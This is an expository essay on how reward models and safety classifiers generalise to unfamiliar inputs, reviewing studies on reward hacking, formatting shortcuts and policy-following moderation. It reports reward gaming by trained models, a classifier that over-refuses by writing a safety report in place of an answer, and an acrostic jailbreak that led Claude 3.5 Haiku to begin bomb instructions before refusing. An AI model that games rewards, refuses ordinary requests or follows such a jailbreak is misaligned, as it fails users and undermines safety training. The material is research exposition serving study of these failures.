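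Some detectors also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that the usual test exaggerates how much this helps, because its unfamiliar images come from the same collection as the training examples. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one fitted detector scored 94.5 per cent in the usual test but 74.7 per cent on a collection it had not trained on. A formula with nothing fitted to unfamiliar images scored 80.8 per cent. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection. A detector is itself a classifier, so the category "unfamiliar" can generalise as oddly as any other category.

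Detectors can also miss things that people would easily notice. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports tests on images with ink marks added. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 83.7 per cent when the marks resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on, but only 62.1 per cent when they didn't. A plausible explanation is that the network's representation keeps little information about colours that were useless in training, which makes marks in those colours hard to detect.

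### Features for familiar names

Language models sometimes decline to answer questions about people they have never read about, so something in them must respond to unfamiliarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active for one group and not the other.

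Researchers found features that worked for all four kinds of name they tested. A "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

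These interventions were about twice as large as all the model's normal activity at that point, so they don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues therefore altered the weights so the model could no longer represent the "unknown" feature. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. Because the feature has much the same effect for players, films, songs and cities, it is a good candidate for an implicit rule, in Davies's sense, to decline if the name is unfamiliar. The features were present before Google trained the model to chat, so the chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

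In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and features for known names suppress it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that false answers often arise when these features suppress the circuit by mistake. This could happen when a model recognises a person's name but hasn't learned the fact the user asked for.

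It is easier to detect whether a model recognises a name than whether it knows a fact. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was active in text about undisclosed or unknown information and helped predict which of a model's answers would be wrong. Its AUROC was 73.2 per cent, well above chance but too low to rely on.

### When several reward models agree

Developers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a response is unfamiliar. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, using the same data but different random starting points. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost identical. But two reward models built from different language models chose different winners from 16 new responses more than half the time. Disagreement increased as the researchers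 trained a language model to score highly on one of the reward models, because the language model's responses became less like those the reward models were trained on.

So disagreement between reward models does help to indicate that a case is unfamiliar, and combining their scores helps. In one test scored by a larger reward model, summaries chosen by the average of five reward models beat ordinary summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those chosen by a single model.

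The reward models also made some of the same errors, which therefore did not show up as disagreement between them. In one task, about 8 per cent of the responses in the human data were lists. After training against five reward models at once, the language model produced lists about half the time. In another task, its summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from their training data.

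Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that comparing scores cannot uncover a shared error. If three reward models all give a response 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may be wrong by 3. The scores are the same either way, so only outside evidence can tell the difference. They also use a formula for how far averaging reduces error:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

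J is the number of reward models, σ² is the variance of each model's error, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.625σ², about the same as for 1.6 independent models. In tests with real models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training against a large enough group of reward models would work as well as training against a perfect one, provided their errors average out to zero, which shared errors don't. In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

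Using models from different developers may not help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, and also read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one way of reading the verdicts, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent), and with another way of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher.

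Contradictions can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also accept that it is more than 72, they must share a mistake. Among statements that both models accepted in their written answers, up to 37 per cent were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were. But the test misses the error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

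### Strange cases that a rule covers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether a rule applies to them. A 21-digit sum is unfamiliar to a network trained on sums of up to twenty digits, but the rule for addition clearly covers it. A warning would be useful if the network can't add beyond twenty digits, and unnecessary if it has learned a procedure that works at any length.

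A case can also resemble the training examples and still lie outside what the model learned. Suppose a website removes threats, and a user quotes a threat she has received in order to ask for help. Her comment closely resembles many that moderators have removed, so a detector based on similarity would not flag it as unusual, but a good moderator would leave it up. Exemplars could help only if the system had learned to give enough weight to the difference between making a threat and reporting one.

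Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request that was strange in form but clearly fell under a rule. The model normally refuses to explain how to make a bomb. The researchers gave it a few odd words whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked how to make one. The model put the word together letter by letter, without first representing what it would spell, and began to comply, refusing only after it had written a sentence of instructions. Just after it wrote "bomb", the features the researchers found that might have led to a refusal were at most 30 per cent as active as for a plain request.

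Like Kant's physician, the model failed to recognise a case that its training had prepared it for. When the researchers strongly activated a bomb-making feature at that word, the model could refuse immediately. It had lacked activity in an ordinary feature, which suggests that recognising a case can itself depend on a learned mechanism. A general warning that the prompt was unusual would not have been enough, because harmless word puzzles are unusual in the same way.

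## What a reward model carries over to responses it has never scored

Developers can state the rule that a model should not explain how to make a bomb, but nobody has stated a general rule for which of two responses is better, so a reward model has to learn one from judges' comparisons. Many different rules fit those comparisons, and something else has to determine which one the model learns.

### What comparisons leave open

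The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and judges compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't relate the scores for one prompt to those for another. A recipe that scores 6 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 4.

Comparisons can also leave scores open within a single prompt. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Judges compare two responses in prose, A and B, and two in bullet points, C and D, but never compare prose with bullet points. Here are two sets of scores:

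| Response | Form | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | prose | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | prose | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | bullet points | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| D | bullet points | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Both scorings give A a 69 per cent chance of beating B, and C a 75 per cent chance of beating D, so they fit the recorded comparisons equally well. But A's chance of beating C is 52 per cent under the first scoring and less than 1 per cent under the second. Under the second, even the worse list easily beats the better piece of prose.

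Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scorings that the reward model could learn, they calculate

(average squared difference between their gaps, over the compared pairs) ÷ (variance of the difference between their scores, over the responses that matter)

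Connectivity is the lowest value that this ratio can take. For the two scorings in the table, the numerator is 0 and the denominator is 6.25, so connectivity is zero. If one in a hundred comparisons compared a list with prose, the numerator would be 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 and the ratio would be 0.04. With one in ten, the ratio would be 0.4. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the learned gaps, which grows as connectivity falls and no longer exists when connectivity is zero.

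Accuracy also depends on the margin, the true gap between two responses. If the true gap is 2 and the learned gap is off by 1.5, the reward model still ranks the two correctly. The same error could reverse the order of two responses whose true gap is 0.5.

To see whether this matters for real data, the researchers trained simple scoring heads on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections. They tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests:

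| Training collection | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two collections concentrate on safety. SHP has smaller margins than either but better connectivity, and it gave higher accuracy. However, PKU-SafeRLHF has by far the lowest connectivity and still gave slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, so connectivity does not fully predict accuracy. Another reward model determined which answers counted as correct, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model.

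In practice, a network does give lists and prose definite relative scores, because it computes both from the same weights. If it could respond only to accuracy, it could not add 5 to the score of every list, and the comparisons within each group would be enough to determine how lists score relative to prose. But a large network can also respond to bullet points, so its inductive bias determines what the comparisons do not, as with the function on nineteen numbers.

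Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Suppose judges pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70 per cent of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the scores that come closest to the judges' choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If all three pairs are equally common, the closest scores are equal, and the reward model predicts 50 per cent for every pair even though the judges had a clear preference in each.

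### Two ways of computing a score

Most reward models have a scoring head, the weighted sum that turns the final representation into a number. Developers can also do without one by training a language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. They can then read a score off the model's probabilities:

score = β × ln(probability of the response after training ÷ probability before training)

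Here β is a fixed positive number. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled a response's probability, the response's score is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call a reward model explicit if it has a scoring head, and implicit if it computes reward from the probabilities the language model assigns to a response. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss function, yet earlier studies found that implicit models tend to generalise worse.

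One suggested reason was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. On new puzzles, implicit models scored the valid route above an invalid one 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for explicit models, even though the implicit models never produced a valid route themselves.

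The formula makes this possible. If training raises the probability of a right answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves a wrong answer's probability unchanged, the right answer gets the higher score, even though the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues found a better explanation in how the two kinds of model respond to wording. They calculated how one training step on a chosen and a rejected response changes the score of a new one. For an explicit model whose representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

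h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the representation of a response together with its prompt. The new response gains if its representation is more like that of the chosen response. This is the arithmetic of a kernel machine, with the language model supplying the measure of similarity.

In an implicit model, the change also depends on which words the responses share. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes others less likely, including words with nearly the same meaning. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

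Researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so training had led the implicit models to rank nearly all the paraphrases the wrong way round.

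With ordinary training data, the difference was smaller and did not always favour explicit models. These are average accuracies for reward models built on six language models with up to 8 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
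| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models generalise poorly to new wording, but those trained on chat did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage.

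### Every possible one-word answer

An explicit reward model handles paraphrases well because it relies on representations that its language model learned before anyone collected preference comparisons. These representations can also give it preferences that no developer asked for.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences by having ten publicly available reward models score every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of text that a language model handles as a unit. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

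Two reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest scores went to slurs, words for violent crimes and "pathologist". The Llama model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but it ranked "homosexuals" second-lowest, below "jihadists".

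Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minorities appear disproportionately in the rejected responses in safety data. A reward model could fit those comparisons by lowering the score of any response that contains such a word. To learn that the word itself is harmless, it would need other comparisons in which the word appears in good responses.

The ranking only partly reversed when the question asked for the *worst* thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, which is reasonable, since a fragment of code answers neither. A few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

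Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, this still held clearly for eight of the ten models on the "worst thing" question, but for only two on the "best thing" question. Language models learn to assign higher probabilities to common words because they are trained to predict text, and some of this may have carried over into the scores.

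### Where "love" and "freedom" come from

In a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated the difference between "love" and "freedom". They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, or personal achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion, or relationships (such as "friends" and "love").

Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even in versions trained only to predict text.

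The ten reward models also differed in their training, so the researchers trained some of their own. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings, and saved each reward model every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and held steady from about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model's scores for words such as "choice" rose, as did the Llama model's scores for words such as "families", but the gap never closed.

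That run used about 77,000 comparisons. The researchers repeated it with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The gap depended much more on the amount of data than on its source, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to shrink it substantially. Even then, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write and may have preserved these leanings too.

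These controlled runs cover only small models and one-word answers, so they don't show how much the inherited leanings affect the scores of full-length responses, or why the gap lasts. It may last because of low connectivity, though neither team tested this. Judges probably rarely have to choose between a response that favours freedom and an equally good one that favours love, so two reward models could agree on nearly every recorded comparison and still rank these words differently.

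### Length, polish and agreement

Preference data can also give a reward model odd preferences. If careful answers tend to be longer and better presented, the model can predict judges' choices fairly well from length and presentation. It will then score a careless answer too highly if that answer is long and well presented.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for such shortcuts without a fixed list. The researchers trained a language model to read two responses and suggest what made a reward model score one of them higher. To test a suggestion, they added the feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. Even the most successful version's suggestions passed both tests only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o's, so a plausible explanation of a reward model's score is quite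 likely to be wrong.

In one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six likely shortcuts. Suppose a user asks how accurate a program will be, and the right answer is about 70 per cent. The reward model tends to favour a response that

- repeats the answer in other words,
- writes "anticipate" where "expect" would do,
- restates the details of the question,
- brings in related measures that the user didn't ask about,
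- sounds more definite, with "should" in place of "can", or
- adds a confidence figure that nothing in the question supports.

He and colleagues then added these shortcuts to the worse response in many pairs and retrained the reward model on them. Its accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. But retraining on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on targeting the shortcuts. The targeted pairs made more difference on a second test of bias, where they raised accuracy from 69.0 to 74.5 per cent, while ordinary comparisons raised it to 70.1 per cent.

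Other researchers change the network's internal activity without changing its weights. For *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 500 responses with headings, bold type and similar formatting, then removed the formatting but kept the words. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into more readable features, to find ten features that responded strongly and consistently to formatting. They set these features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the first few layers, where networks tend to process the surface of a text.

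Averaging the results for six reward models gives these accuracies:

| Which answer has the better formatting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The models had been getting some of the cases in the first row right for a bad reason, so the fall there is not necessarily a loss. If formatting had stopped mattering, the three figures in the last column would be about equal. The difference between the top and bottom rows shrank only from 42 to 30 points, so most of the effect of formatting remained.

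A cruder edit by Sun and colleagues reversed one model's preference for formatting instead of removing it. After they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain responses from the network's activity, the model was 81.5 per cent accurate when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but only 20.8 per cent accurate when the right answer did.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the scoring head. Imagine a representation with two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and a head that weights them by 1 and 2. A long wrong answer at (5, 1) scores 7, and a short correct answer at (1, 2) scores 5. Halving the weight on length gives both answers 4.5, and setting it to zero gives the wrong answer 2 and the correct one 4.

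Because real representations don't have a separate number for length, the method estimates the direction in which the representation changes as responses get longer, more confident or more flattering to the user's opinions, and reduces the head's weights along that direction. For each new set of responses, it finds which of these attributes affect the scores most and corrects for those. On cases where the wrong answer has the better formatting, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for a retraining method.

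Edits like these assume that an attribute is irrelevant, or at least has too much influence everywhere. This assumption fails for length, because a one-sentence response is enough for a yes-or-no question but too short for a request for complete instructions. As Dancy argued about moral reasons, the same feature can count in favour of one thing and against another. A scoring head with a single weight for length can't allow for this unless the representation already relates the response's length to what the user asked for.

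### Four prompts, four different best answers

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can make this kind of adjustment. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each make a different response the best one. In one task, all four responses define armed robbery. The short, formal response is best for a user who wants a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one is best for a user preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt comes in three wordings with the same meaning.

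A reward model that applied one fixed standard for a good response would choose the same response for all four prompts and be right a quarter of the time. Random guessing would be equally accurate on average. Zhou and Li tested 24 systems, some reward models and others language models prompted to act as judges. The best system chose the right response 49.27 per cent of the time.

The top score came from Qwen3-235B, a general language model that ranked all four responses at once. It gave the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 16 per cent of the time. A reward model with a scoring head and only 8 billion parameters did almost as well, choosing correctly 49.16 per cent of the time, and it gave the same order 58 per cent of the time. Given only two responses, it chose correctly 70 per cent of the time.

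The results also support Razin and colleagues. Zhou and Li tested an explicit and an implicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family, and the explicit one chose correctly 39 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the implicit one.

Language models wrote all the test's prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks. The test measures sensitivity to style, but not whether a reward model can recognise a false answer. Still, the best system scored 49 per cent, so even it adjusts to the user's request only part of the time.

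### Why optimisation finds the weak spots

Developers may have a language model generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score, or train it to produce high-scoring responses. In both cases, the resulting responses are no longer typical of the ones that judges compared.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 equally good responses. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on 990 responses of a familiar kind, and 2 on the other ten, which are of a kind that judges never compared with the rest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest overestimate will average about 0.65 among the 990 and about 3.1 among the ten. The highest-scoring response will therefore usually be one of the ten, and its score will be far too high. The reward model underrates some unfamiliar responses just as badly, but those errors don't offset the overestimate,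 because nobody selects the responses with low scores.

Training the language model has a similar effect. The usual method aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ β)

which is the formula for implicit scores turned round. A larger β keeps the language model closer to its starting point. Suppose it answers in bullet points once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores these answers 10 points too high because no judge ever compared them with prose. With β at 1, their probability is multiplied by about 22,000 relative to that of prose, and they grow to 69 per cent of all answers. With β at 2, they reach only 1.5 per cent.

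The reward model in this example could do very well on held-out comparisons, since these would contain hardly any bullet points. Optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where the comparisons constrain the scores least. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained against five reward models, the summaries doubled in length, so this can happen even when several models have to agree.

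Correcting a known shortcut can help. Liu and colleagues used an edited version of RM-Mistral-7B both to select responses and to train two small language models. Another language model judged the resulting responses to contain less padding and flattery than those produced with the original reward model, at about the same quality. Correcting a shortcut removes one source of excessive scores, but optimisation can still exploit others that nobody has identified.

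### A wrong rule or no rule?

A reward model that scores a neatly formatted wrong answer above a plainly formatted correct one could be applying the wrong rule or have no rule for such cases.

"The wrong rule" is a fair description of how reward models treat formatting. Sun and colleagues found features that respond to formatting in many kinds of text, and suppressing them changed the scores in the expected direction. Features found in one reward model also worked in five others built on the same language model. This is good evidence for an implicit rule, in Davies's sense, that formatting counts in a response's favour. The rule is only one influence among many, like a contributory standard in ethics, and a clear enough difference in quality can outweigh it.

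Qwen3-235B's unstable rankings seem more like a sign that it has no rule about which response suits a request. If it had one, it should usually rank the responses in the same order when the request is reworded without changing its meaning. One could always write a more complicated rule that mentions the exact wording, but it would only redescribe the rankings.

In a third kind of case, nobody compared lists with prose. The reward model still gives both definite scores, but the comparisons it was trained on give no reason to call those scores right or wrong. The developers' purpose may provide one. If they wanted clear and accurate explanations, a reward model that scores every list above every piece of prose is wrong by their standard.

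The developers have no intended ranking for some of the responses the reward model scores. More comparisons between lists and prose would correct a preference for bullet points, and editing a few features can weaken a preference for bold type. Neither remedy can establish whether "love" should score higher than "freedom", because the developers would first have to decide which ranking they want, or whether they want one at all.

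## Whether writing the rule down changes how new cases are decided

Once developers have settled what they want, they can write it down as a rule and give it to the classifier, but the rule will still leave some cases open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in 1958, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of clear cases and a margin of doubtful ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this the open texture of rules.

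Better wording changes which cases are unclear but doesn't eliminate them. A council that bans vehicles from a park could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which allows ordinary bicycles and excludes cars. But this definition also excludes electric wheelchairs, and it leaves unclear whether an electric bicycle counts when its motor is off. According to Hart, lawmakers can't avoid this problem because they don't know what cases will arise and haven't decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. For example, a council that was thinking about peace and quiet hasn't yet weighed it against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

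Hart's problem arises only in borderline cases, but Kant's regress arises even in clear ones, because something still has to recognise a car as a vehicle. If Hart and Kant are both right, a written rule should give a classifier only limited help.

### The same posts judged by rules and by past decisions

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. They collected 4,000 posts: 1,000 at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as violations, 1,000 that resembled those but had no label, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

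General-purpose models that can read text and images then judged the same posts. In one setup, the prompt contained a policy of about 3,000 words that defined each violation, explained the principles behind the definitions, and gave detailed rules with exceptions. In the other, the prompt contained past decisions on ten posts for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. The models' weights did not change in either setup.

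In the random posts, 2.7 per cent broke the rules, so a model that labelled every post safe would be right 97.3 per cent of the time but catch no violations. Majumdar and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Bluesky's own system, which combines automatic detection with human moderators, had a precision of 1.00 on the random posts but a recall of 0.12. Its F1 was 0.22, below the ordinary average of 0.56, because F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system therefore can't score well by flagging a few obvious cases and missing the rest.

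Three of the models did much better than that with either kind of guidance:

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | past decisions | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
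| GPT-5.6 | past decisions | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The best scores for rules and examples are almost identical. But the random posts include only about 27 violations, so each one changes recall by nearly four percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little.

Similar F1 scores can also come from different mistakes. When given past decisions, Gemma 4 caught far more violations than when given the written policy, but it raised more than two false alarms for each violation it caught. The detailed rules instead roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. A likely reason is that these rules include exceptions, while a collection of violations shows what Bluesky acts on but not why it leaves similar posts alone.

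The models' performance also depended on which past decisions they saw. They did best with the most typical violations. When the researchers instead chose the violations most similar to the post under review, performance fell sharply because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude. A model that judged by resemblance would make this error even with the closest examples, because Bluesky had labelled every one of them a violation.

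Chan and colleagues found that large models can infer rules from examples in a prompt, so giving a model examples does not force it to decide by similarity. Whether it is given a written policy or examples, a model has to recognise rudeness in posts that neither mentions, and it learns to do this in its earlier training. The written policy specifies which kinds of rudeness count.

### What a written rule adds

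A rule should be most useful when it contains something a model could not have guessed. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the text a model read before it judged a post. Some prompts contained a one-sentence definition of the violation, others three safe and three unsafe posts chosen at random, and others a full policy that an AI agent had drafted after searching the web.

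Across five kinds of violation, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 0.75 with the definition, 0.71 with the examples and 0.79 with the drafted policy. The three ranked in the same order for a second small model. The one-sentence definition therefore worked better than six random examples and only slightly worse than the long policy, presumably because the models already had a fair idea of what "hate" and "violence" mean.

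Written rules made a much bigger difference in a test on advertisements, which used a company's own policy. Without the policy's section on financial claims, a model's F1 for such claims was 0.50. The company's expert-written section raised it to 0.83, but a section drafted from the web raised it only to 0.60. Verdicts on these claims depended on the company's own compliance wording and on details of disclaimers, which web pages don't contain. For misrepresentation in general, the expert-written section raised F1 only from 0.71 to 0.74.

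This fits Hart's picture quite well. A newcomer who knows English would still need the council to tell her that bicycles count as vehicles in its park, but she would need much less guidance about cars.

### Classifiers that keep applying the old rule

Some classifiers apply a written policy poorly because they have already learned a different one. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that its F1 was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 when its prompt contained Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from reached 0.44 with the same policy, so the specialised training had made the model worse at applying Bluesky's rules.

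In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of this in image classifiers. They wrote five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and people labelled the same images under each. Every image is safe under the most permissive policy, while even a picture of a couple embracing is unsafe under the strictest. Many images come in pairs that differ only in the offending detail, such as a weapon in one and a camera in the other.

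When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the verdicts of the most permissive policy, it scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four. Every correct answer in its training was "safe", so it could get them all right without using the policy. A model that never flags anything has an F1 of zero, which would explain its scores on the other four policies.

QwenGuard-7B is a better example, because its developers trained it on both safe and unsafe images. It scored 84.57 on the benchmark that came with its training data but averaged 32.76 across the five policies, compared with 48.68 for a general-purpose model of the same size. Under a policy that explicitly allowed historical displays of guns, QwenGuard flagged an image of an old revolver in what looked like a museum. When asked to choose how many cars were approaching in a street photograph, it wrote a safety report instead of answering.

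Piao and colleagues instead rewarded a model for verdicts that matched the policy in its prompt. With training images edited into matching pairs, the average rose to 49.43, barely above the general-purpose model's. The benchmark contains only 128 images, so even that small gain is uncertain.

Classifiers like these use the same fine-tuned weights to identify what an image shows and to judge it under the old policy. A new policy in the prompt changes their decisions only if those decisions still depend on the prompt after training.

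### Turning the policy into a question

One way to keep the verdict open is to train a classifier on many policies at once. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, did this with a small model that receives a text or image together with a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the program calculates

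score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

This is the same as σ(yes − no), and the program compares it with 0.5, as in the film-review classifier.

The training set has about 54 million examples, and the researchers paired the same harmful text with different questions. If a text urges someone to burn down a house, the correct answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging violence and "no" to one about a related kind of harm. This pairing matters because a model that only detected harm would give both questions the same answer, so a model has to use the question to get both right.

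The researchers tested Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies using a separate list of 52 categories, whose names and boundaries differed from those in training. Its F1 was 91.3 per cent. In a related test, the underlying language model flagged nothing before safety training. Training on public collections gave an F1 of 61.1 per cent, and adding the specially written pairs raised it to 84.4 per cent.

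The same classifier did badly on Bluesky, however. Majumdar and colleagues report that it flagged 34 per cent of random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose model from the same family. This may be because nearly all Bluesky posts are harmless and the policy is thousands of words long, whereas in the developers' test most wrong answers confused one harm with another and each policy was a single question.

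Shieldstral classifies a new case in a single pass through its weights, which process the question and the content together. The question determines which of its learned distinctions the model applies. Ten of the twelve broad groups in the developers' test have a rough counterpart in the training data, so the test shows that the model can apply new boundaries between familiar harms. It gives little evidence of how the model would handle a policy that depends on a distinction it never learned.

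### Describing the case before judging it

Another arrangement uses separate models for recognition and judgement. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) used it in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* to find advertisements that mislead people about the page they link to. A content model summarises the advertisement and the page separately. A policy model then gives a verdict based on the summaries and the written policy, without access to the originals.

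This makes it possible to train the policy model without any real violations. The researchers started with honest advertisements and had a third model write summaries of misleading versions, such as one where the page contradicts the advertisement. The resulting system had an F1 of 93.58 per cent on misleading advertisements, compared with 93.73 per cent for a system also trained on real violations.

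These figures are close, but they make the achievement look larger than it is, because a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt and no further training already reached 91.78 per cent. The gain on honest advertisements, from 64.14 to 78.21 per cent, is more impressive. Still, the policy model learned what counts as misleading from material that another model made up, and that other model must have drawn on what it had learned about deceptive advertising in its own earlier training.

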